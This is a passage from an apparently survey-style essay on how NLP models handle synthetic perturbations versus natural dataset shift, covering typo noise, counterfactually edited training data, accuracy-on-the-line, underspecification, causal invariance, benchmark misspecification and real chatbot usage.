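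- They used a transformer, the network design behind current language models, and Belinkov and Bisk used an older recurrent network.

Karpukhin and colleagues credit the deletions and insertions, and their own test mostly supports them. Without deletions in the mixture, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.3 points. The other differences may have mattered a little. Training on swaps alone raised their score on real errors by 1.5 points, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's swap-trained system did slightly worse on real errors than the one trained on clean text. Nobody in either study ran the older recipe on the newer system, so we can't fully separate the contributions. Still, a third of the real errors in the German sample were missing letters, so it isn't surprising that training on deletions helped.

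People made the errors that both studies call natural, but a program chose where to put them and how many to use. In the hardest German condition, it misspelled 39% of the words. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore also tested their system on MTNT, a collection of unedited Reddit posts with translations, which is a dataset shift in the narrow sense. Training on artificial errors made no real difference there. The score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English.

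They point out that Reddit posts don't contain many misspellings. What sets them apart is new words, foreign words, loose grammar and emoticons, along with shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique", which no random typo would produce. Another approach did help on the same posts. For *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019), the researchers wrote rules that imitate the peculiarities of social media text and also used machine translation to imitate its noise, and this recovered part of the lost quality. Those methods require knowing the target text well enough to imitate it. (The gain on real Wikipedia edits that Wu and colleagues found after retraining on synthetic ones may be another case of imitation, if it survives the control they left out.)

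### Reviews rewritten to change their verdict

Typos don't change the right answer, but in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained models on edits that do. A simple classifier trained on film reviews had learned a shortcut, treating "horror" as a strongly negative word and "romantic" as a positive one, although both describe a genre. So they paid crowdworkers to rewrite each review to reverse its verdict, without any unnecessary changes. A rewritten horror review still contains the word "horror" but now praises the film. In the combined data, the word appears equally often with both verdicts, so it no longer helps the classifier predict the verdict.

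The main claim for this method, called counterfactual augmentation, is about performance on new datasets. The researchers trained some models on 1,700 reviews together with their rewritten versions, and others on 3,400 unedited reviews. In a follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so that a model could not gain by favouring one verdict. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, first after training on unedited reviews and then after training on the edited pairs.

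| New test data | Original test sets | Balanced test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 → 85.1 | 80.0 → 83.3 |
| Tweets | 79.3 → 82.9 | 72.6 → 82.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 → 89.4 | 84.3 → 86.6 |

Here artificial edits to old items clearly improved performance under dataset shift, with the amount of data held equal, but the improvement depended on the quality of the edits. When the follow-up replaced the human rewriters with four programs that turn positive text into negative and vice versa, BERT did worse on Amazon reviews when its training data included any program's output than when it contained only unedited reviews.

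The follow-up also tested whether the edited words were the ones that matter. The researchers replaced those words in the training reviews with random ones and trained a simple classifier on the altered reviews. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. Replacing the other words had removed some cues that worked only for films.

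### Why the same method failed on inference

The gain did not appear in natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared two RoBERTa models, one fine-tuned on 1,700 SNLI sentence pairs plus edited versions of them, 8,300 pairs in total, and the other on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. The two models did equally well on MNLI, whose sentences come from ten other sources. Adding the edited pairs did give better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone. But if an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no reason to pay for edits.

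Models trained on the edited pairs did worse on one artificial test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to the end of the second sentence of each pair, which does not change whether it follows from the first. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing shortcut, the association between negative words and contradiction.

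Joshi and He (2021) confirmed and explained this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Workers asked to make one sentence contradict another can easily do so by inserting "not". Contradictions therefore made up an even larger share of the items with a negative word in the edited data than in SNLI. On MNLI items that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on SNLI pairs and 55.7% after training on the edited pairs.

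Their other explanation applies to any minimal edit. Suppose a photograph is described as showing two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from the description, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction. The word "two" appears in both sentences, so the pair doesn't teach a model to use numbers. If a test item has "three children" instead, the model may miss the contradiction. The edit that makes "horror" uninformative does the same to every valid clue that the worker left unchanged.

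Joshi and He analysed how training on edited texts affects a simple linear model. They split the features of a text into valid ones, whose relation to the label holds everywhere, and spurious ones, whose relation can change. If the edits flip all the valid features, the model gives the spurious ones zero weight, as intended. If the edits flip only some, the model also gives zero weight to the remaining valid features, because they become uncorrelated with the label. When the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model performs worse than one trained without the edits.

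They found the same effect in real data. They sorted the edits to SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. When trained on pairs in which a worker had only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% when trained on unedited SNLI. But it scored 67.8% on edits that replaced single words, compared with 75.2% for unedited data, and 55.0% on negations, compared with 69.3%. The scrambled words in translation showed the same pattern, with a larger effect. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit.

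Variety also explains why the benefit depends on the amount of data. Edited SNLI pairs helped on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, unedited pairs tended to add new clues, while new edits repeated old ones. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 different four-word sequences in their unedited data and 42,500 in the same number of edited pairs. Stronger pre-trained models also gain less from edited pairs. When Joshi and He fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the edited SNLI dataset and on unedited pairs, BERT did about equally well on MNLI with either, while RoBERTa scored 73.8% after unedited pairs and 70.0% after edited ones.

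Later work on sentiment supports the same explanation. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely than minimal edits allow, and got better results on new domains than minimal edits did. The amount of added data also matters. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written counterfactuals equal to 4% of a film review dataset improved accuracy on all the new datasets, and by more than human-written ones did. Accuracy began to fall when the added data reached 85%, but rose again when the entire training set was augmented.

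The two tasks probably differ in which clues carry over to a new dataset. A worker who flips the sentiment of a film review changes words like "great" and "awful", which mean much the same in a review of a kettle. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on nearly any word in either, so a few editing habits cover much less of what a model needs there.

### Training on generated problems

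Recent experiments train language models on generated problems, mostly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Templates suit this method because a program can produce and mark as many problems as needed. According to the review of earlier work in *ReSyn* (2026), several groups found that training on a small number of templated tasks carried over to competition maths.

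The gains vary a great deal. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained two models with 3 billion parameters on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error of about 1.2. On MATH, Llama 3.2 gained 1.1 points and Qwen2.5 gained 9.7.

A gain like Qwen's may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each one. On 500 MATH problems, the model's accuracy rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated worked examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But the untrained model scored 13% largely because it did not put its answers in the required format.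 On GSM8K, where it already did so, accuracy went from 83% to 82% after imitation and to 88% after reinforcement learning, and this five-point gain is the better estimate of how much the training improved performance on other problems. In the REASONING GYM tests, the GSM8K prompt included eight solved examples and the MATH prompt none, so format could also account for part of Qwen's larger gain on MATH.

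*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a wider jump, from logic puzzles to maths. After general pre-training, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained only on logic puzzles, and it improved on hard maths benchmarks as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A bonus for less predictable reasoning added another 7 points at k = 32. General pre-training normally includes a lot of maths, so the puzzles may have taught the model to search more persistently with knowledge it already had.

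These results show that artificial training material can raise scores on problems that people wrote for other purposes. They provide less evidence about perturbation, because the generated problems are new rather than edits of old ones. The reported gains are also mostly measured against the model before training, rather than against a copy trained on the same number of ordinary maths problems. An experiment closer to the randomised study of question writing would train one copy of a model on GSM8K problems with changed numbers and another on equally many newly written problems, then test both on problems from a different source.

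## Why the two tests rank models differently

In several of the training experiments, models trained on edited or adversarial items scored higher on similar items but the same or lower on new datasets. What each test estimates helps explain why.

### What each score estimates

Let P be the distribution of a model's training data and P′ another distribution for the same task. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a model f on an input x whose right answer is y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A dataset shift test estimates the average loss under the second distribution:

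loss on new data = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from P′.

A perturbation test stays near the points of the first distribution. It takes items from P, applies edits t from a set T (such as every way of putting one typo into a sentence), and estimates one of two quantities:

average perturbed loss = E[ℓ(f(t(x)), y)], with (x, y) from P and t picked at random from T;

worst-case perturbed loss = E[max over t in T of ℓ(f(t(x)), y)], with (x, y) from P.

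If an edit changes the right answer, the new answer replaces y. The model's sensitivity to the edits is its loss on the edited items minus its loss on the unedited items.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a test a shifted evaluation if it measures average performance on a second distribution, which can be a new dataset or the old one with the same transformation applied to every item. The average perturbed loss is therefore also a loss on new data, but with a P′ made by editing P. Such an edit changes one feature of the text by as much as the experimenter chooses and leaves most of the rest alone, whereas a new source changes many features at once, by amounts the experimenter doesn't choose.

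### Two models and one shortcut

Suppose two classifiers decide whether a product review is positive or negative. Model A relies on words of praise and complaint, and is right on 80% of reviews everywhere. Model B answers "negative" if the review mentions a refund and "positive" otherwise. This shortcut matches the label on 90% of reviews in the source data and 85% on a new shopping site.

A tester then edits the source reviews to reverse the shortcut. The tester removes the mention of a refund from every review that has one, and adds a mention that doesn't change the verdict, such as "I didn't ask for a refund", to every review that doesn't. B is now right only on the 10% of reviews where the shortcut used to fail.

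| Test | Shortcut matches the label | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source reviews | 90% | 80 | 90 |
| New site | 85% | 80 | 85 |
| Edited source reviews | 10% | 80 | 10 |

The edited test correctly shows that B ignores the content of the reviews. But a shop that chose A on that evidence would get a model that scores five points lower than B on the new site. The edited test predicts the ranking on new data only where the shortcut matches on fewer than 80% of items. At 75%, A would be the better model even though the shortcut would still be a much better guide than a coin toss. The ranking on the edited test also depends on how many items the tester edits. If the tester reversed the shortcut in only one review in eight, B would score ⅞ × 90 + ⅛ × 10 = 80, and the two models would tie.

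Real models usually combine both habits. Let w be the share of reviews on which a model follows the shortcut, and suppose that it uses the words of praise and complaint on the others. Let m be the percentage of new reviews on which the shortcut matches the label. The model's accuracy on the source data is 80 + 10w, and its accuracy on the new data is 80 + (m − 80)w. Eliminating w gives

new accuracy = 80 + [(m − 80) / 10] × (source accuracy − 80).

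Models with different values of w lie on a straight line when plotted. On the new site, where m is 85, the line has a slope of +0.5, so each extra point on the source data goes with half a point more on the new site. On the edited reviews, the slope is −7. The models are the same on both tests, so the difference in slope comes only from m.

### Accuracy on the line

On real datasets, models that are more accurate on test data from the training distribution are usually more accurate on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed this for over 3,000 image models, from random forests to neural networks. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale, and the points often fell almost exactly on a line. For a reproduction of the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models.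 For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

Older theory did not predict that models' accuracy after a shift would often be far below their old accuracy and still predictable from it. Its guarantees have the form |acc_P(f) − acc_P′(f)| ≤ d(P, P′), where d measures how far apart the two distributions are. When the shift is large, such a bound allows a model's new accuracy to lie anywhere in a wide band around its old accuracy.

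Miller, Taori and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which this happens. There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An input is a list of d numbers whose average is μ for one class and −μ for the other, with random noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers according to the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

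s = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The probit scale recovers s from the accuracy. Now let the data shift, so that the class average becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

new s = (α/γ) × old s + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine of the angle is close to zero and the line is nearly exact. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in one of their simulations, a classifier that scores 95% before the shift scores about 87.5% after it, and one that scores 80% falls to about 72%.

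The argument assumes that Δ does not depend on θ, and an attack violates that assumption. If an adversary inspects a classifier and picks the Δ that harms it most, the cosine becomes −1. That Δ generally won't be equally harmful to another classifier, so two models with the same accuracy on the original distribution can get very different scores. The search in a worst-case perturbation test has a similar effect. Pre-training can violate the assumption in the model's favour, because a model that has already seen data like the shifted data may have weights that suit Δ.

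Noise can also weaken the linear relationship between accuracy on clean and perturbed data, even when it isn't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. Suppose one classifier uses a strong feature, with class average 1 and noise 1, and another uses a weak but precise feature, with class average 0.1 and noise 0.1. Both have s = 1 and are right 84% of the time. If someone adds noise of size 1 to every feature, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 76% and the second's to 54%. Miller, Taori and colleagues found this effect in CIFAR-10 photographs. When they added equal noise in all directions, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on noisy ones poorly, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

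Some artificial edits preserve the trend, however. Simulated fog on CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.990. Natural shifts can also break the trend. On Camelyon17, where models detect breast cancer in tissue images, networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (guessing) to 95% on a new hospital. In the theory, the trend depends on whether the shift affects all the models in the same way, which has no necessary connection to whether the shift is natural or artificial.

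### When better at home means worse elsewhere

In the refund example, the trend turns negative once m falls below 80. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*) looked for negative trends in real data. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found none and reported that more accurate models did not overfit to features that fail elsewhere.

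Teney and colleagues used ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained and that differed only in random seed. They retrained the last layer of each network for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they trained many versions of the last layer at once, with a penalty for relying on the same features. As accuracy on the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy on the new one first rose and then fell.

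The earlier study could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers that had trained for ten passes, and plotted those from all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal scores on the home data and very different scores on the new hospital's, as in Wenzel and colleagues' plot for this dataset. Researchers who keep only the models with the best home score can miss the trends too, because they discard models that are less accurate on the home data but more robust. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five further datasets, but they concede that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

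Their theory uses a regression to predict a number y. One feature has the same relation to y in every environment. Another, the spurious feature, equals y plus noise, and the amount of noise varies between environments. They prove that adding a spurious feature to a model lowers its error in the training environment and, if the noise changes enough, raises it elsewhere. Suppose the reliable feature alone predicts y with an error variance of 1, and the spurious feature's noise has variance 0.25 in training. The best model there puts a weight of 0.8 on the spurious feature and 0.2 on the reliable one, and its error variance is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2. If the noise variance rises to 4 elsewhere, the same weights give 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6, compared with 1 for the reliable feature alone. The model does worse because the spurious feature is noisier than it was in training, even though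 its relation to y has not reversed.

This may also explain the bent trends in BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to models learning shortcuts before the task itself. While a model is learning a shortcut, its score on new data falls if the shortcut does worse than guessing on that data, which would fit the curves for natural language inference. If the shortcut does about as well as guessing, the score stays almost flat, as it did at first in question answering.

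Teney and colleagues found another example in published results on language. In a 2022 comparison by Gokhale and colleagues, in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores were inversely related on three natural language inference benchmarks, whose test sets differ greatly from the training data. The relation was positive for question answering, where the shifts were milder.

They therefore arrange the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line for small shifts to a falling one for large shifts. Size doesn't fully explain the patterns, though, because a new dataset can look very unlike the old one while every shortcut still works. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test data come from a region of inputs that the training data did not cover, while the process that produces the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, associations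 that held in the training data weaken or reverse. A question about a kettle review and a sentence full of typos are both largely diversity shifts. HANS, whose sentence pairs penalise word matching, is a correlation shift. Ye (2022), in *OoD Bench*, compared methods for improving generalisation on benchmarks dominated by one or the other, and found that methods that were strong on one kind of shift had limitations on the other.

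Shortcuts aren't the only possible cause of an inverse trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved that, for linear classifiers, noisy data and nuisance features (those with no bearing on the answer) can be enough to produce one.

Mania and Sra's explanation of why positive trends are so common, summarised by Teney and colleagues, also shows how an edited test can change a ranking. If the better of two models gets every item right that the weaker one does, and some others too, then changing how often each item occurs cannot put the weaker model ahead. Mania and Sra need only the looser assumption that a better model rarely misses an item that a worse one gets right. Models A and B are far from meeting it, because A correctly classifies 80% of the reviews on which the shortcut fails and B none of them. Such reviews are rare in ordinary data, but reversing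 the shortcut makes them much more common.

### Equal scores at home, different scores under stress

If the refund shortcut matched the label on only 80% of the source reviews, every mixture of the two habits would score 80% on them, so that score could not distinguish A from B. On the edited reviews, A would score 80% and B 20%, with the mixtures in between.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns depends on details such as the random initial weights. Their example is the standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they can't be used to determine β and D separately. The values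 β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) fine-tuned five copies of BERT, which differed only in the random seed of their pre-training, 20 times each on the inference dataset MNLI. The 100 resulting models scored almost the same on ordinary test data, between 83.4% and 84.4% on genres in the training data and between 83.8% and 84.7% on genres outside it. They differed much more on most of the tests in HANS and in a set of perturbed items, which had spelling errors or an added phrase such as "and true is true".

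Moving to new genres is a mild dataset shift, and all 100 models handled it about equally well. Researchers who tested only that shift would have concluded that the models were interchangeable.

A model's rank on the ordinary test also said little about its rank on most of the stress tests. The rank correlation was 0.07 for HANS, 0.08 for items with extra word overlap and 0.05 for items with antonyms, none of which differs clearly from zero in a sample of 100 models. Spelling errors were an exception, at about 0.4. This fits the idea that a typo mostly makes the ordinary task harder, while HANS tests for a particular shortcut. The stress tests mostly agreed little with each other either. HANS had correlations of between −0.1 and 0.2 with the rest, so a model that resists one perturbation may be no better than its siblings at resisting another. (The unstable correlations that Boglioni and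 colleagues found between shifted datasets, within single training runs, point the same way.)

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with an older explanation, in which training data reward a shortcut and so every model trained on them learns it. If that fully explained the failures, two identically trained models would fail in the same way. The large differences between seeds mean that some of the 100 models avoided a shortcut without losing ordinary accuracy, and that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture or training method. Comparing two training methods on HANS therefore requires several random seeds of each.

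Equally accurate models can also perform differently under natural shifts, as they do on Camelyon17. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data that did about equally well on British participants in a large medical database. Their performance on participants from other backgrounds varied far more, and its rank correlation with their performance on British participants was only 0.135. Natural shifts, like perturbation tests, can therefore separate models that perform alike on the original data, but mild shifts often don't.

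In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues theoretically analysed simple neural networks whose first layer has random weights. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on data from the training distribution. For either one, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other. The shift exploits a weakness that came from the random weights, not the task. Edits that TextFooler generates to fool one network often fail against another, possibly for a similar reason.

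### When passing a perturbation test helps on new data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when a model that passes perturbation tests should also do well in a new domain. Let X be a text, Y its label and Z something that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film under review. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

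f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A perturbation test checks whether a model is invariant to genre on a few pairs of reviews. If changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review changes the predicted star rating, the model is not invariant.

The benefits of invariance depend on the direction of causation between text and label. A film's star rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer already holds and then writes down, so the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal direction. MNLI is anti-causal too, because its annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. In the causal direction, the text produces the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful.

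Their central theorem covers new domains in which the causal structure and the overall share of each label stay the same, and only the non-causal association between Z and Y changes. Such an association can come from a confounder, a common cause of both. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes and also get more helpfulness votes. It can also come from selection, for example if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many. For such domains, the invariant model with the lowest expected loss at home also has the lowest expected loss of all invariant models in the new domain, if one of three conditions holds:

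- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious. This means that, once one knows Z, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains everything useful for predicting the label.
- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the text.

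The theorem applies only to comparisons between invariant models, so it doesn't contradict the refund example, in which B beats the invariant model A on the new site. To compare invariant models with all others, Veitch and colleagues consider the worst domain that the assumptions allow. If the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z occurs with more than one label, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance of all models. A shop therefore has reason to prefer A if it has no idea how the refund shortcut will behave next year, but not if it knows that m will stay near 85.

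If the association is not purely spurious, invariance can discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of enthusiastic reviewers who write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful, so sentiment affects helpfulness through detail. A model that must ignore everything sentiment influences must also ignore this detail, even though the detail is useful in every domain.

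One can't fully check invariance because it concerns texts that nobody wrote, but the theory implies patterns that one can check in ordinary data. In the anti-causal case, an invariant model's predictions for texts with the same label must have the same distribution whatever the value of Z. In the causal case with confounding but no selection, its predictions for all texts, regardless of label, must have the same distribution whatever the value of Z. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other.

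Researchers tested two training penalties, each suited to a different causal structure, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In the anti-causal task, models predicted whether a product carried the tag "Clothing". In the causal task, they predicted whether readers had found the review helpful. In both tasks, the researchers made the label depend on the review's sentiment in the training data, then changed that dependence in the test data. Ordinary models learned to use sentiment, and in the causal task they did worse than chance when the association was reversed strongly enough. The penalty that matched the task's causal structure made models less sensitive to swapped adjectives and more accurate across the new domains, but somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. The mismatched penalty sometimes made models more sensitive to the swaps.

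The result was similar on MNLI, where models can use negative words as a shortcut to predicting contradiction. The matching penalty greatly improved results on the group of items with the lowest accuracy and only slightly lowered the overall score. The other penalty did not help.

An ordinary dataset shift, such as a move from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews, changes much more than the association between a shortcut and the answer, and the theorem does not cover the other changes. Veitch and colleagues also write that it is not obvious how to apply their ideas to question answering, so the theory does not guarantee that a model which ignores Jia and Liang's distracting sentences will do better on questions about Amazon reviews.

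### Do natural benchmarks let shortcuts pass?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the strong positive trends on natural test sets reflect a flaw in the test sets, rather than showing that shortcuts do little harm outside the laboratory. A benchmark can reveal reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcuts fail in its test data. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose such reliance, and show that the positive trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most datasets in the leading benchmarks they audited still had a positive trend, and they call these misspecified.

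Chest X-rays are the standard example of what such a benchmark can miss. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. If the X-rays from a second hospital also show patients who have already been treated, the model will do well there too, and a developer will see a reassuring trend. But the model will fail on the undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

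In the refund example, the new site is a misspecified benchmark in this sense. The shortcut is slightly weaker there than at the original site but still better than A's judgement, so the ranking favours B. Under the conditions in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a related paper, a benchmark can expose the shortcut if the shortcut either reverses or loses enough signal relative to noise.

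Pooling can hide the problem even when the test set includes items on which the shortcut fails. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on 15% of the new site's reviews. A gets 80% of these reviews right, and B gets them all wrong. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples in the new data that the models most accurate on the original data got wrong. The researchers separated these from examples that were just hard to classify. They found coherent subsets, sometimes over half of the test set, in which higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on the new data.

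If this argument extends to reading comprehension, the new SQuAD test sets, on which scores closely follow those on the original, would be poor tests of whether a model takes shortcuts. It could also partly explain why FreeLB and RXF brought no gain on new question-answering datasets in Awadalla and colleagues' tests, since removing a shortcut doesn't raise scores on data where the shortcut still works.

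One possible reply is that a benchmark can be misspecified for one purpose and sound for another. B is the better model for the new site, so a test that ranked A first would mislead the shop. If shortcuts mostly survive a change of source, a representative test should show that. This reply is much weaker for X-rays, where a few failures matter more than average performance.

Choosing benchmarks by the trend they produce is also risky. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation that researchers prefer datasets without accuracy on the line. A collection chosen this way would be good at exposing shortcuts but, like ImageNet-A, would exaggerate how often failures occur. The same applies to subsets that researchers find by looking for the best models' mistakes. In the refund example, such a subset exists for every value of m below 100, including those where B is the better choice. Salaudeen, Chiou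 and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. This avoids part of the problem, because before looking at the scores the researcher picks an event that probably broke old associations.

A positive trend doesn't always mean that the shortcut still works. Suppose every model in a comparison follows the refund shortcut on half the reviews, and the models differ only in their accuracy on the other half, which ranges from 70% to 90%. Their scores range from 80 to 90 on the source reviews and from 40 to 50 on the edited reviews, where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. The points form a perfect rising line, although every model loses 40 points because of the shortcut. The trend can therefore be positive because the models share a weakness, so Teney and colleagues' advice to include more varied models applies to any audit that judges a benchmark by this trend.

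A perturbation test can also estimate how often a model follows a shortcut, which a natural benchmark does not show. For the mixed models in the refund example, the gap between the original and the reversed reviews is 80w points, so a model that loses 40 points follows the shortcut about half the time. A small labelled sample from the new site gives m, and the model's predicted score there is 80 + (m − 80) × 0.5. The sample could measure one model's accuracy directly, but m is the same for every model, and a developer can also predict scores for other values of m. If m fell to 60, the model would score 70 and A would still score 80. Real text has many shortcuts, and this calculation covers only the ones that someone thought to reverse.

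## What changes when systems meet real users

Awadalla and colleagues make a claim about generalisation "in the wild", but most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks. Benchmark datasets may contain natural text, but researchers have selected and cleaned it, and have often paid people to write it, as with SQuAD's questions. Judging how close either kind of test comes to real use requires looking at what people send to working systems and whether test scores predict the results those people get.

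### What people ask for

Finding an answer in a passage is a small part of what people do with chatbots. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared a large collection of requests to GPT models with standard NLP research tasks. Requests for design and planning were common, but benchmarks neglected these tasks or tested something different under the same name. Of 1,000 random prompts from WildChat, the chat collection that Seegmiller and Preum used, 61.9% asked for assistance or creative writing and only 6.3% for factual information, according to a count cited in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025).

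Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. They also followed about 12,000 individual users and found that their habits hardly changed. The overall shift came mostly from new users, whose requests differed from those of earlier users. This is a dataset shift rather than a synthetic perturbation, because the mix of requests changed without anyone editing existing ones.

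A test made of factual questions would therefore have represented Copilot's traffic in April 2024 quite well and WildChat's badly. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active ones, and that much of its later data consists of identical templates, as if programs had sent them. Results from WildChat, including Seegmiller and Preum's loss rates, may not hold for typical users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat users write and revise requests for stories, points out that companies keep most of their logs private, so it is hard to say how large the skew is. Usage also changes over time. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to mid-2025.

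### Language and topics over time

The text a system receives changes over time, even if its task stays the same. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from one period and tested it on text from another, for eight tasks on tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They kept each test set fixed and varied the age of the training data, so the performance loss they report is a target drop.

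The size of the loss depends on the task. For each step in time between training and test data, a model that guesses a politician's party from a tweet lost 7.72 F1 points on average, and one that identifies the publisher of a news article lost 5.46. A model that predicts the star rating of a Yelp review lost only 0.26. (A step is one year for tweets and reviews and two years for news.)

The party task also shows why a source drop can mislead. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a source drop of 43.0 points. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the same year's tweets, so the target drop was 29.6 points. The other 13.4 points of the source drop reflect a harder test. The 2015 model lost accuracy partly because the balance between the parties changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to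 one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

This is also a dataset shift, and it would be hard to imitate by editing existing text. In 2015 a researcher could have swapped the names in old tweets, but could not have known what the parties would be arguing about five years later. The rebuilt SQuAD sets don't measure this shift, because Miller and colleagues deliberately took their text from around the time of the original.

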